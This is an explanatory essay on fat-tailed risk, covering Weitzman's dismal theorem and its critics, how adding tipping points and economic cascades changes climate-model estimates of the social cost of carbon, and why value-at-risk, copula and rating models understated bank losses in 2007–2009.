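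Nordhaus based an objection on economic history. He collected output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at every ten-year period. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of those periods. The worst case was Liberia, which lost 89% between 1984 and 1994 during its civil war. War and the oil market explain most of the largest collapses, and none of the deadliest natural disasters caused one. Nordhaus estimated k at about 3 from how the frequency of collapses declined with their size. With that value, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if α was at least 4, and economists usually put α well below that.

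Part of this is a mistake, because the slope Nordhaus measured is for the probability of a fall *at least* as deep as a given one, while k describes the density and is one lower. A slope of 3 therefore gives a k of 2, and α needs to be only 3. For collapses of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimated slope is 2.4, give or take 0.75, so an α of 2.4 would be enough, and the standard α of 2 is within the margin of error. The data still favor Nordhaus's conclusion, but they do not rule out strong tail dominance. They also contain no worldwide collapse, in which the planet could not import food or receive aid as Liberia could.

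Finally, Nordhaus pointed out that the theorem contains no policy. If nobody can deflect the worst asteroids, they may make the expected loss infinite without giving anyone a reason to do anything differently. A decision depends on how much a policy changes the tail. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, describes several later papers that develop this point. Larry Karp noted that if society can set aside some consumption that is certain to survive, future consumption can't approach zero, and the infinity disappears. Antony Millner found that if cutting emissions thins the tail enough, a small cut may be sufficient, even though the first bit of the cut has infinite value. But if cutting emissions barely thins the tail, the total amount worth paying becomes infinite again.

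### What remains without the infinity

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the infinity a "side show". Anyone can remove it by putting a limit on utility, temperature or damage, but the answer then depends on the limit, and the data do not determine what the limit should be.

Weitzman's 2009 article had already done this with a floor on consumption, below which civilisation dies. The floor depends on how much people would pay to avoid death. Studies suggest that individuals value their lives at roughly 100 times their annual consumption, so they would give up about 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying. The equivalent number for civilisation is presumably higher, but nobody knows by how much. If V is that number, p is the probability of catastrophe and α is 2, the share of consumption worth paying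 to avoid the catastrophe is pV/(1 + pV). The table shows this share for a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5%.

| V | Floor on consumption (share of today's) | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure, and the others follow from the same formula. The floor deals with the asteroid objection, because if V is 1,000 and the probability is one in 10^20, the whole world should pay only about a tenth of a cent. At a probability of 0.5%, the floor does not settle the answer, which still ranges from a third of consumption to nearly all of it.

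The probability is just as hard to pin down. Weitzman compared two distributions of climate sensitivity, one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed, that agree at both 3 °C and 4.5 °C:

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail (Pareto) | Thin tail (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 6% | 2% |
| 10 °C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |

At 10 °C they differ by a factor of 20,000. We can't tell which is right from evidence about the middle of the distribution, which is most of the evidence we have. In a passage reproduced on the blog The Old Canard (2014), Nordhaus similarly concedes that in many cases the data "speak softly or not at all" about how likely extreme events are.

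Weitzman thought that the burden of proof should fall on those who assume a thin tail. If a policymaker finds a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally convincing, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner who gets conflicting advice about fire insurance has good reason to buy it. This is sensible as long as losses have a limit, which is why Weitzman needs the floor on consumption as much as his critics do. Without a limit, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the fat-tailed model is right would be enough to decide the policy.

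### How much the tail changes real estimates

A fat tail in temperature has little effect if the damage function is mild. Weitzman noted that the version of DICE then in use reduced output by only 19% at 10 °C of warming, which over two centuries is like cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. So even a substantial chance of 10 °C barely changes the average outcome.

This helps explain why later studies disagree. Conte and Kelly report that Christopher Costello and colleagues tried ceilings on temperature between 20 °C and 50 °C, and found that the amount worth paying to eliminate climate damage stayed between 3% and 5% of consumption. This is weaker support for ordinary cost-benefit analysis than it looks, because they assumed that 11 °C of warming would cost only 20% of GDP. Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault put a floor under consumption instead. With the floor at 0.5% of today's level,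 it was worth paying 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming. Lowering the floor to a ten-millionth of today's level raised that to 99%. Pindyck capped marginal utility and found cases in which a thin tail justified paying more than a fat one, so the fatness of the tail does not by itself determine how much to spend.

Other work suggests that climate change has weak tail dominance. Quiggin (2018), in *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. Most of the things people insure against, such as car crashes, are less likely than that in any given year. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs into an integrated assessment model. The welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail, but the discount rate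 could still matter under plausible assumptions. This counts against Weitzman's suggestion that the tail makes the argument about discounting secondary.

Learning could also reduce the importance of the tail. Nordhaus argued that if the climate turns out to be very sensitive, people will see temperatures rising fast and can cut emissions harder. Weitzman answered that the damage is slow to reverse, since about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would remain after a century of zero emissions. The models that Conte and Kelly review mostly support Nordhaus. In one by Kelly and Tan, observations over the first few decades thin the tail considerably, and policy can then change course. Slow feedbacks take longer to detect but also leave more time to react. But these models assume that the planner acts promptly on the evidence, and real governments may not.

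An analyst can also miss a rare extreme outcome by accident. Many modellers represent uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. If most of the expected loss comes from an outcome with a probability of one in 100,000, a set of 10,000 runs will miss it about nine times in ten, and the results will look reassuringly stable.

An uncertain estimate of the value of preventing warming can still support a fairly certain decision. Conte and Kelly cite a DICE estimate that eliminating carbon emissions from the world economy would cost 7.4% of GDP. If preventing warming is worth more than that, the recommendation is to eliminate emissions, whether it is worth 10% of GDP or 99%. The tail matters most when plausible estimates of this value fall on both sides of the cost, as Costello's 3–5% and Newbold and Daigneault's 10% do.

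Nordhaus (2011) concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. That seems right, and it means that the dismal theorem does not discredit every climate model. But a model's result can still depend on extreme outcomes whose probabilities the data do not establish, and Nordhaus's earthquake example suggests how to check. The modeller can include rarer and worse outcomes, one step at a time, and see whether the recommended policy stops changing. In a model like DICE, the modeller also has to vary the damage function, because one that assumes mild damage from extreme warming will make the policy look stable however much warming the modeller includes.

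## What changes when tipping points and knock-on effects are added to climate models?

If climate-economy models understate risk because they leave out cascades, adding cascades should raise their estimates. Several teams have tried this, and their estimates rose by anywhere from a slight to an enormous amount, depending on which links they included.

### How one tipping element pushes another

A tipping element is a large part of the Earth system that a small extra push can switch into a different state. It is like a chair you lean back in, which returns to its place until it passes a certain angle, then falls over and does not come back by itself. The Greenland ice sheet may be a tipping element because, as it melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster.

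Some tipping elements affect all the others by changing the global temperature. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases carbon dioxide and methane, which warm the planet. Others affect a particular element directly. Meltwater from Greenland makes the North Atlantic less salty, which weakens the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm water north. Links can also be stabilising. A weaker AMOC brings less heat to Greenland, which slows the melting there.

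### Eight tipping points in one model

*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the economic cost of tipping points and their knock-on effects. Dietz and colleagues found 52 papers on the economics of tipping points. Many represented a tipping point as little more than an arbitrary cut to world GDP or a sudden jump in climate sensitivity, but 21 represented the physics at least roughly. Dietz and colleagues rebuilt the components of ten papers and joined them in one integrated assessment model, which calculates damage country by country. They ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs.

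Without tipping points, the average social cost of carbon was $52 a tonne. With all eight it was $65, an increase of 24.5%.

| Tipping point | What happens | Change in social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean methane hydrates | Frozen methane under the seabed escapes | +13.1% |
| Permafrost | Thawing soil releases carbon | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Seas rise | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | Seas rise | +1.8% |
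| Indian summer monsoon | Floods and droughts in India | +1.3% |
| Amazon rainforest | Dying forest releases carbon | +0.1% |
| AMOC | Some countries warm less | −1.4% |
| Arctic sea ice and snow | The feedback from melting weakens as the ice runs out | −1.7% |
| All eight together | | +24.5% |

More than half of the increase comes from methane hydrates, which are also among the least certain components. Other published scenarios for the methane release give increases of 4% to 49%. The Amazon figure looks implausibly low because the model counts only the carbon from the dying trees, equal to about five years of current fossil fuel emissions, spread over 50 years. It assigns no cost to the loss of the forest itself.

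Dietz and colleagues also ran each tipping point on its own and added up the results. The total was again 24.5%, because harmful and helpful interactions cancelled out. Among the six tipping points that raise the cost, interactions increased the total from 27.6% to 28.9%. Almost all of the extra cost in this model therefore comes from individual tipping points rather than from one setting off another. However, the model leaves out 12 of the 56 possible interactions, and Dietz and colleagues call their overall figure a probable underestimate.

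The increase can be much larger than the average. In a larger set of 32,000 runs that also varied the emissions, the discounting and the way damage affects the economy, the average increase rose to 42.8%, and tipping points at least doubled the social cost of carbon in about one run in ten. In *Costly tipping points*, Gernot Wagner, one of the team, warns that readers who focus on the headline figure of 25% would miss this one-in-ten chance, which is perhaps the most important point.

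### Are the damages implausibly small?

Dietz and colleagues estimated that tipping points would reduce consumption per person by about 1% at 3 °C of warming and 1.4% at 6 °C. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022), in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, called the 1.4% figure "inconceivable". The Earth was last as warm as it would be at 6 °C of warming about 40 million years ago, and they could not see how people could lose so many critical parts of today's climate and be only 1.4% poorer.

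This was partly a misreading. In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the 1.4% is what tipping points add to the much larger damage from warming itself. In most of their letter, Keen and colleagues criticised a separate equation for harm to ecosystems and health, which assumes a 2% loss at 2.5 °C. The 2% came from government spending on the environment in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by only 0.5 °C. Keen and colleagues therefore assigned the 2% loss to 0.5 °C of warming, which makes the damage catastrophic at about 3.5 °C. But Dietz and colleagues had left that equation out of most of their analysis. The correction is also no better than the original, because it assumes that all American environmental spending in the 1990s was a response to climate change, when much of it went on problems like smog and dirty rivers.

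The letter's complaint about the AMOC is stronger. In the model, a weaker AMOC makes the world slightly richer because it spares some countries from damaging heat. Keen and colleagues instead cite research that predicts a "catastrophic" decline in food production. Dietz and colleagues had already acknowledged that their model leaves out changes in wind, rain and fisheries. A user who believes that a weaker AMOC would ruin harvests can't adjust the model to reflect this, because it contains no such mechanism. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist who co-wrote the letter, had also warned in Inside Climate News' *New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points* that most economic research ignores the disproportionate effect of extreme events.

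### Damage that does not fade

One setting in the model of Dietz and colleagues matters far more than all eight tipping points. It is a number, φ, that controls how much of a loss carries over to the next year. The model calculates each country's income from a baseline:

Baseline = φ × (last year's income without climate damage) + (1 − φ) × (last year's actual income)

If φ is 1, the economy starts afresh every year, much as it does in DICE. If φ is 0, it never makes up lost ground. In between, a share 1 − φ of each loss survives into the following year, so a one-off loss of $1 eventually costs about

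1 + (1 − φ) + (1 − φ)² + … = 1/φ dollars

This is the simple cascade formula with 1 − φ in place of R. Dietz and colleagues had no firm evidence for any particular value of φ and chose 0.5, which turns each dollar of loss into about two. If φ were 0.1, each dollar of loss would become ten, and if it were zero, the total loss would have no limit.

Over most of its range, φ makes little difference to how much tipping points add. When φ is zero, meaning that damage to the economy is purely permanent, the social cost of carbon rises almost 100-fold, to thousands of dollars a tonne, and tipping points add 87%. Dietz and colleagues reply that the latest evidence does not support purely permanent damage. Still, the assumption about economic recovery deserves more attention than the eight tipping points, because it can change the social cost of carbon almost 100-fold and they change it by a quarter.

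Yongyang Cai, Lenton and Thomas Lontzek had found a much larger effect in 2016. They added five interacting tipping points to a model based on DICE, and the social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116. In their model, one tipping event can make others so much more likely that the social cost of carbon jumps immediately. Both teams based these interactions on the same 2009 survey of experts, so a disagreement about them is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results.

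Two economic choices better explain the difference. Cai and colleagues attached a direct, irreversible loss of output to each tipping point, whereas Dietz and colleagues traced most of the harm through temperature and sea level. Cai and colleagues also changed how strongly society dislikes risk, so part of the eightfold rise comes from that change rather than from tipping points. Dietz and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect when they raised α, the measure of risk aversion, from 1.5 to 2, and the average increase went from 24.5% to 58.2%. The median was only 22%, so a few very bad runs produced most of the change.

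### Cascades over thousands of years

An ice sheet can take millennia to collapse, and economic models give almost no weight to anything that far in the future. A trillion dollars of damage in 1,000 years counts as $48 million today at a discount rate of 1%, and as about a thousandth of a cent at 4%.

*Tipping interactions and cascades on multimillennial time scales* (Couplet and Crucifix, 2025) leaves out the economics and runs a simplified climate model to the year 100,000. It combines 100 emission scenarios with 1,000 sets of assumptions about the thresholds, the speed of collapse and the strength of the links between tipping points, first with the links switched on and then with them off.

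Crossing a threshold turns out not to be enough to tip a slow element. When the links are off, an element survives a temporary overshoot if, approximately,

(3/16) × (Tₘₐₓ − T₊)/T₊ × (t/τ)² < 16

Tₘₐₓ is the peak warming, T₊ is the element's threshold, t is how long the temperature stays above that threshold, and τ measures how slowly the element responds. If emissions total 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly 200 years' worth at current rates, warming peaks at 4.2 °C and stays above 2 °C for about 7,400 years. This example assumes a threshold of 2 °C for both the AMOC and the Greenland ice sheet. With a τ of 18 years for the AMOC, the left-hand side is about 35,000 and the AMOC collapses, so a modeller who assumed it would recover would be wrong. With a τ of 1,964 years for Greenland, the left-hand side is about 3 and the ice sheet survives.

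Links between tipping elements raised the risk of collapse for the AMOC, the West Antarctic ice sheet and low-lying parts of the East Antarctic ice sheet. The links mattered most when emissions were between 2,000 and 3,000 billion tonnes. Below 1,000 billion tonnes, few elements tipped with or without the links, and above 4,000 billion tonnes, most were likely to tip anyway. The links lowered the risk to the Greenland ice sheet, because a collapsing AMOC cools it, and hardly changed the overall risk to the Amazon. Extra warming caused by the elements themselves added up to 10 percentage points to the risk of tipping. Keeping warming below 2 °C cut the risk of tipping events and cascades to roughly a tenth of the risk under current policies.

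These percentages depend on how likely the modellers assumed each threshold to be. Couplet and Crucifix treated every threshold within a published range as equally likely. A referee for *Tipping interactions and cascades on multimillennial time scales* objected that this understates the risk for the low-lying parts of East Antarctica, where the range runs from 2 °C to 6 °C but the best estimate is 3 °C. The referee also noted that the AMOC starts most of the cascades in this model, whereas Greenland does in earlier ones. The difference arises because the modellers chose to make Greenland's effect on the AMOC depend on how fast the ice is melting instead of how much has been lost.

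### Banks, farms and power plants in one model

A model can also have cascades without any tipping elements. In *The role of climate-society impacts in an Integrated Assessment Model*, Muralidhar, Mauritzen and colleagues (2026) used FRIDA, a model that replaces the single damage function with 19 separate ways climate affects society, such as heat slowing outdoor workers and floods wearing out concrete. They switched these effects on one at a time and then all together, using 100,000 variants of the model covering 1980 to 2150.

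In FRIDA, climate damage lowers productivity mainly through loan defaults. When borrowers default, banks lend more cautiously, which is a sensible response to bad loans but doesn't reduce the climate damage behind them. Investment then falls, which reduces innovation and productivity, and in turn tax revenue and spending on cutting emissions. The direct effect of heat on workers caused only about 10% of the lost productivity, and most of the rest came through loan defaults.

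By 2100, crop yields were nearly 30% lower than in a run without climate impacts. They were lower because a poorer world demanded less food and put less into fertiliser and irrigation. The direct effect of the climate on crops was slightly positive, because plants grow faster with more carbon dioxide. Concrete production was 40–50% lower by 2100 and 80% lower by 2150. The gap in economic output also kept widening, whereas the DICE damage function, given the same temperatures, produced a modest loss that levelled off. The one large stabilising feedback was that the smaller economy emitted less, which reduced warming by about 20% by 2150.

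FRIDA also implies that climate change had already made the world about 10% poorer by 2020. Sally Dacie, who used to work in financial data, raised this problem in the public review of *The role of climate-society impacts in an Integrated Assessment Model* and suspected that the model's growth path without climate change was too optimistic. Published research limits the size of most of the other routes, so when the modellers fitted FRIDA to history, the loan route had to account for the shortfall.

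Muralidhar replied, correctly, that small annual differences compound. A 10% gap over 40 years requires growth to be only about a quarter of a percentage point lower each year. But something other than the climate could easily have slowed growth by that much, and the 2016 DICE formula, which Muralidhar and colleagues used for their comparison, gives a loss of only about 0.3% for 2020, roughly a thirtieth of the 10% gap. William Schoenberg, another of FRIDA's developers, agreed that there are no data to determine the size of the loan effect worldwide. An anonymous referee liked the design but noted that the main driver of the results has no historical precedent. FRIDA shows how a cascade through the banks could work, but its numbers for that cascade are close to guesses.

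### Hunger, conflict and political collapse

None of these models includes war as a possible outcome. In 2022, Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers had neglected the ways warming could lead to a global catastrophe. They said the damage could spread through conflict, political instability and financial crisis. For example, a drought raises the price of grain, exporting countries ban exports to protect their own voters, and prices rise further in countries that depend on imports. Some of those countries' governments may then fall. This kind of risk is called endogenous because much of the harm comes from how people react to the drought.

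Kemp and colleagues proposed an "integrated catastrophe assessment" that would combine evidence on mass extinction, on how warming could kill very large numbers of people, and on how societies break down under stress. It would also consider how climate change might combine with other global dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war, and count human responses as a possible source of risk.

The obvious objection is that anyone can invent a chain of events that ends in disaster. If a chain has five steps and each has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.2%. The counterargument is that stress can make every step more likely. If each step has a 70% chance instead, the probability of the whole chain rises to about 17%. Nobody has good evidence for either per-step figure, so the argument justifies studying such chains but gives little reason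 to believe any particular one.

A better objection is that a model without adaptation will exaggerate the danger. Governments can store grain, farmers can switch crops, and people can usually intervene at many points in a chain of disasters. But some of the most important responses, such as importing food or borrowing to rebuild, depend on trade and finance, which a large enough cascade would also disrupt. Adaptation is therefore likely to work well against one bad harvest but much less well against several at once.

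Pielke argues in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* that researchers don't neglect extreme scenarios, since scenarios with very high greenhouse gas levels are common in climate research. This is a fair point about temperature, but it doesn't answer the complaint about social cascades, because a model that doesn't include a route from famine to war won't reveal one when run at 5 °C.

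Some researchers have begun to map these links. *Critical intervention points for European adaptation to cascading climate change impacts* (2025) combines data for 102 countries with chains of events that researchers and stakeholders worked out together. It traces how climate damage elsewhere could reach the European Union through trade, finance, human security and foreign policy, and it identifies water, farming and violent conflict among the places to intervene. Officials can use such a map to decide where to look, but it does not estimate the expected loss.

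The critics are right that adding missing links raises the estimates, but how much depends mostly on links that nobody has measured well. Permafrost, ice sheets and the other physical tipping points add perhaps a quarter to the social cost of carbon, with a small chance of much more. The very large increases come from assumptions about lasting economic damage and failing loans. War and political collapse, which could matter most, have no credible estimate. (Lenton also co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, as well as the 2016 study and the letter against Dietz and colleagues, so the case for large damages rests on fewer independent voices than the number of papers suggests.)

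Finance is the social link that researchers have the best chance of measuring, because banks keep detailed records and economists have already observed one cascade spread through the world's financial system, in 2007–2009. But Chenet (2026), in *Finance and Earth system tipping points*, considers the connections between finance and the climate poorly understood and underrepresented in current research.

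## Why did banks' risk models understate the losses of 2007–2009?

When American house prices fell, many homeowners with poor credit records stopped paying their mortgages. Securities built from those mortgages then lost most of their value, although many had the highest credit rating. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, put the losses on one type of these securities at $34 billion for Citigroup, $26 billion for Merrill Lynch and $22 billion for UBS. Banks had modelled the risk of their daily trading, and credit rating agencies had modelled the risk of the securities, but both sets of estimates were far too low.

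### Value at Risk

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. If a bank's 99% VaR is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's head of financial stability, traces the measure to the stock market crash of 1987. J.P. Morgan's chairman then wanted a daily report on how much the bank could lose if the next day was fairly bad. Regulators began using VaR in 1997.

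The simplest way to estimate VaR is to calculate what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days and rank the results. The fifth-worst loss is roughly the 99% VaR. Another way is to fit a bell curve to past returns and take the loss 2.33 standard deviations below the average.

Neither method measures how much the bank loses on the days beyond the threshold. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash. The trade earns $10,000 a day but has a one in 200 chance each day of losing $1 million. Since the bad day comes less than 1% of the time, the 99% VaR shows no loss, and this would be true even if the bad day cost $100 million.

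Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, such as the worst 1%. Half of this trader's worst days bring a loss of $1 million and half bring the usual $10,000 gain, so the expected shortfall is $495,000. If each loss were $100 million instead, it would be about $50 million. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank capital, replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its rules for market risk. It also told banks to measure risk under stressed conditions, and stopped assuming that banks could close any position in ten days. ABA Banking Journal reported that the committee expected these changes together to raise the affected banks' market risk capital by a median of 22%.

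But expected shortfall can only average the losses in the data. The trader has a 29% chance of getting through a year without a bad day, and anyone who estimates expected shortfall from such a year will also find no loss. Real companies made this trade, including the insurer AIG. Haldane reports that AIG lost more than $60 billion on contracts that insured lenders against default.

Before 2007, the data in banks' risk models came from an unusually calm decade. Haldane compared 1998–2007 with much longer British records, some going back to the 17th century. Economic growth varied about four times as much over the long run as in that decade, and inflation seven times as much. When Haldane added the crisis to the data for a group of British banks, their VaR rose by almost 60% on average. The error was larger for rarer events. An insurer who relied on the calm decade would have charged about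 45% too little to cover any fall in share prices, and nearly 90% too little to cover only the part of a fall beyond 50%.

### "25 standard deviation" moves

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One of its main hedge funds had lost 27% since the start of the year. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how often such a day should occur if returns follow a bell curve:

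| Size of loss (standard deviations) | Expected once every |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3 billion years |
| 25 | 10¹³⁵ years |

The universe is about 14 billion years old, so the bell curve was wrong, or Goldman had badly underestimated the standard deviation, or both. Under a fat-tailed alternative, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 300 years. Daily share prices have roughly this fat a tail. Dowd and colleagues reject fat tails as a defence, arguing that even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher than the bell curve's would be negligible. That is true, but a fat tail can raise the probability by much more. Several such losses in a row would still be extremely unlikely if days were independent, but turbulent days tend to cluster.

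David Viniar's remark to a newspaper is limited evidence on its own. In *One Question for David Viniar*, Salmon points out that markets that month were volatile, but not as volatile as the remark implied, which suggests that Goldman was using a standard deviation from quieter times. The mistake was not unique. The economist John Kay notes that Viniar's successor reported a "20-plus standard deviation" event when the Swiss franc lost its peg. An exchange rate moves little while a central bank holds it near a fixed level, so a standard deviation calculated from that period understates how far the rate can move once the bank stops.

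### How risky loans became safe securities

Bankers made safe securities out of risky loans by pooling many loans and selling claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have lost all their value.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives the example of a layered security backed by two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. The senior layer fails only if both bonds default. The probability of this is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the bonds always default together, in which case the senior layer is no safer than either bond. Its rating therefore depends on how closely the defaults are linked, which the rating agencies had not needed to know when they rated one company at a time. By 2007, about 60% of these layered securities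 were rated AAA, the highest rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

The effect is much larger with more loans. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a senior layer that loses money if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 27,000. If instead 2% of loans default in nine years out of ten and 32% default in the tenth, when there is a recession, the senior layer loses money about one year in ten, or roughly 2,700 times as often. The average default rate is 5% in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at that average could not tell them apart.

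The rating agencies allowed for correlation between loan defaults. They used versions of the Gaussian copula, which combines many separate default probabilities into one joint distribution. The model gives each loan a random score, and the loan defaults if its score is low enough. The scores follow bell curves and have a fixed correlation chosen by the analyst, as if each score depended partly on the general economy and partly on luck specific to that loan.

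| Assumption about the 100 loans | More than 15 default | More than 25 default |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.004% | 3 in a trillion |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3 | 8% | 2.5% |
| Nine good years and one bad | 10% | 9% |

If the last row is correct, the copula with a correlation of 0.3 is fairly accurate at 15 defaults, but its figure at 25 is less than a third of what it should be. Increasing the correlation to 0.44 makes any two loans default together as often as they do in the last row, but raises the 2.5% to only about 4%.

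The copula also lacks tail dependence, which means that the most extreme failures hardly ever occur together in the model. At a correlation of 0.3, if two loans each have a 5% chance of default and one defaults, the other has a 14% chance of defaulting too. If each has a 0.1% chance, that figure drops to 1.5%, and if each has a one in 100,000 chance, it drops to about 0.1%. Haldane observes that in real crises, however, correlations between asset prices move towards one.

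### Pools made of pools

The worst losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), layered securities of the kind just described, whose pools held mortgage securities instead of loans. Each of those mortgage securities was already a layer of a pool of mortgages. According to MacKenzie and Spears, the rating system that the agency Standard & Poor's introduced in 2001 used a correlation of 0.3 between two mortgage securities of the same type, the same as for two companies in one industry.

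This was probably much too low, because pooling removes private luck. One homeowner loses a job and another gets divorced, but across 1,000 homeowners such things average out, and what remains is mostly what they have in common, such as house prices. If the defaults of any two mortgages have a correlation of c, the default rates of two pools of n mortgages have a correlation of

c/(c + (1 − c)/n)

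If c is only 0.01 and n is 1,000, the correlation between the two pools is 0.91. Real pools held mortgages from different regions and years, so their correlation was lower, but two large pools are still much more correlated than two companies.

Repackaging also magnified small errors in estimated default risk, mostly when loans were layered twice. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and took from each pool the layer that absorbs losses between 6% and 12%. They then pooled those 40 layers and divided them into layers again. The new 6–12% layer earned an AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' default probability to 7.5%, its rating fell to the BBB range, the lowest that counts as investment grade. At 10%, it lost half its expected value, while the senior layers of the original 40 pools lost only 0.01% of theirs. CDOs built from other layered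 securities grew from 2.6% of the market in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

The rating agencies also got the default probabilities wrong. In March 2007, Fitch's staff told an investment firm that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said that if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period, the model would "break down completely" and the damage might reach the AAA layers.

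### When everyone follows the same model

Better data could have corrected much of this, but not the assumption that prices are unaffected by the people measuring them.

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare markets with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so badly on its opening day in 2000 that it had to close. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and if thousands walk at random, the pushes cancel out. But when a gust moves the bridge, everyone adjusts their footing at the same moment, which moves it further. The engineers later found that the wobble grew sharply once more than 156 people were on the bridge. A model that treats the walkers as independent puts the probability of them all falling into step at almost zero, even though it is almost certain with enough people on the bridge.

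VaR can synchronise traders in the same way. A fall in prices makes markets look more volatile, which raises every bank's VaR. Banks that have reached their VaR limits sell, and prices fall again. Danielsson (2009), in *The myth of the riskometer*, argues that a financial model therefore changes the system as soon as people use it. Well before the crisis, Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, simulated a market with and without VaR limits and found that widespread use of them made slumps deeper and longer.

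Borrowing has a similar effect, and here the size of the feedback is easy to work out. A fund with leverage of 25 holds $25 of assets for each $1 of its own money. If its assets fall by 1%, it loses a quarter of its own money, and to get back to the same leverage it has to sell about 24% of its assets. Suppose that many funds hold the same assets, and that prices fall by 0.03% for each 1% of their holdings that they sell. The first fall of 1% then causes a second of 0.72%, and so on. This is the cascade formula from the start, with

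R = (leverage − 1) × 0.03

| Leverage | R | Total fall after an initial fall of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.4% |
| 25 | 0.72 | 3.6% |
| 30 | 0.87 | 7.7% |

A value-at-risk (VaR) model has no term for how much one fall in prices causes further falls. It estimates losses only from past falls, most of which happened when leverage was lower or fewer funds held the same assets.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund founded in 1994, is the best-documented case. It bought assets that seemed slightly underpriced, bet against similar ones that seemed slightly overpriced, and waited for the prices to converge. It made about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996. The profit on each trade was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily, and its leverage ratio passed 25. Other firms copied the trades. Danielsson and Shin describe how this narrowed the profits and encouraged everyone to borrow more.

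LTCM had trades all over the world, but most of them were the same bet, that certain prices would converge. On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors everywhere rushed into the safest assets, and those prices moved apart. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month, 44% of its capital, and could not sell its huge positions without making its losses worse. In September fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a default. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the fund's models had underestimated both its risk and the effect of its own positions on markets.

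Danielsson and Shin call such a collapse "a near certainty" under the right conditions, but those conditions are easier to identify in hindsight. Engineers could calculate how many walkers would make the bridge wobble, while nobody had a similar threshold for hedge funds in 1998. Danielsson and Shin also accept that ordinary risk models work well enough when traders hold varied positions, which is most of the time. However, banks hold capital to absorb losses in the periods when traders' positions are too similar for those models to work.

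### Were incentives the real cause?

A popular explanation is that the mathematics was at fault. In *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) called the Gaussian copula the formula that killed Wall Street, though he added that people ignored warnings about it because it was making them so much money. The rival view is that the cause was this willingness to ignore warnings for profit, and that bankers would have found a way to take the same risks with any model.

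A lot of evidence supports the rival view. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed bank modellers, and of the five who gave an opinion of the copula before the crisis, four were critical, including people who had helped to develop it. They kept using it because traders' bonuses depended on it. A bank could count the expected profit on a ten-year trade on the day it was made, provided its accountants accepted the model, and accountants liked the model everyone else used. Alternatives appeared in the late 2000s, but only one bank in the study adopted the one its modellers had built.

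The rating agencies had an incentive not to examine securities too closely, because the firms selling them paid for the ratings. An analyst at one agency wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Haldane recalls a banker telling officials before the crisis that banks tested themselves only against mild shocks because, in a severe one, staff would lose their bonuses and probably their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank.

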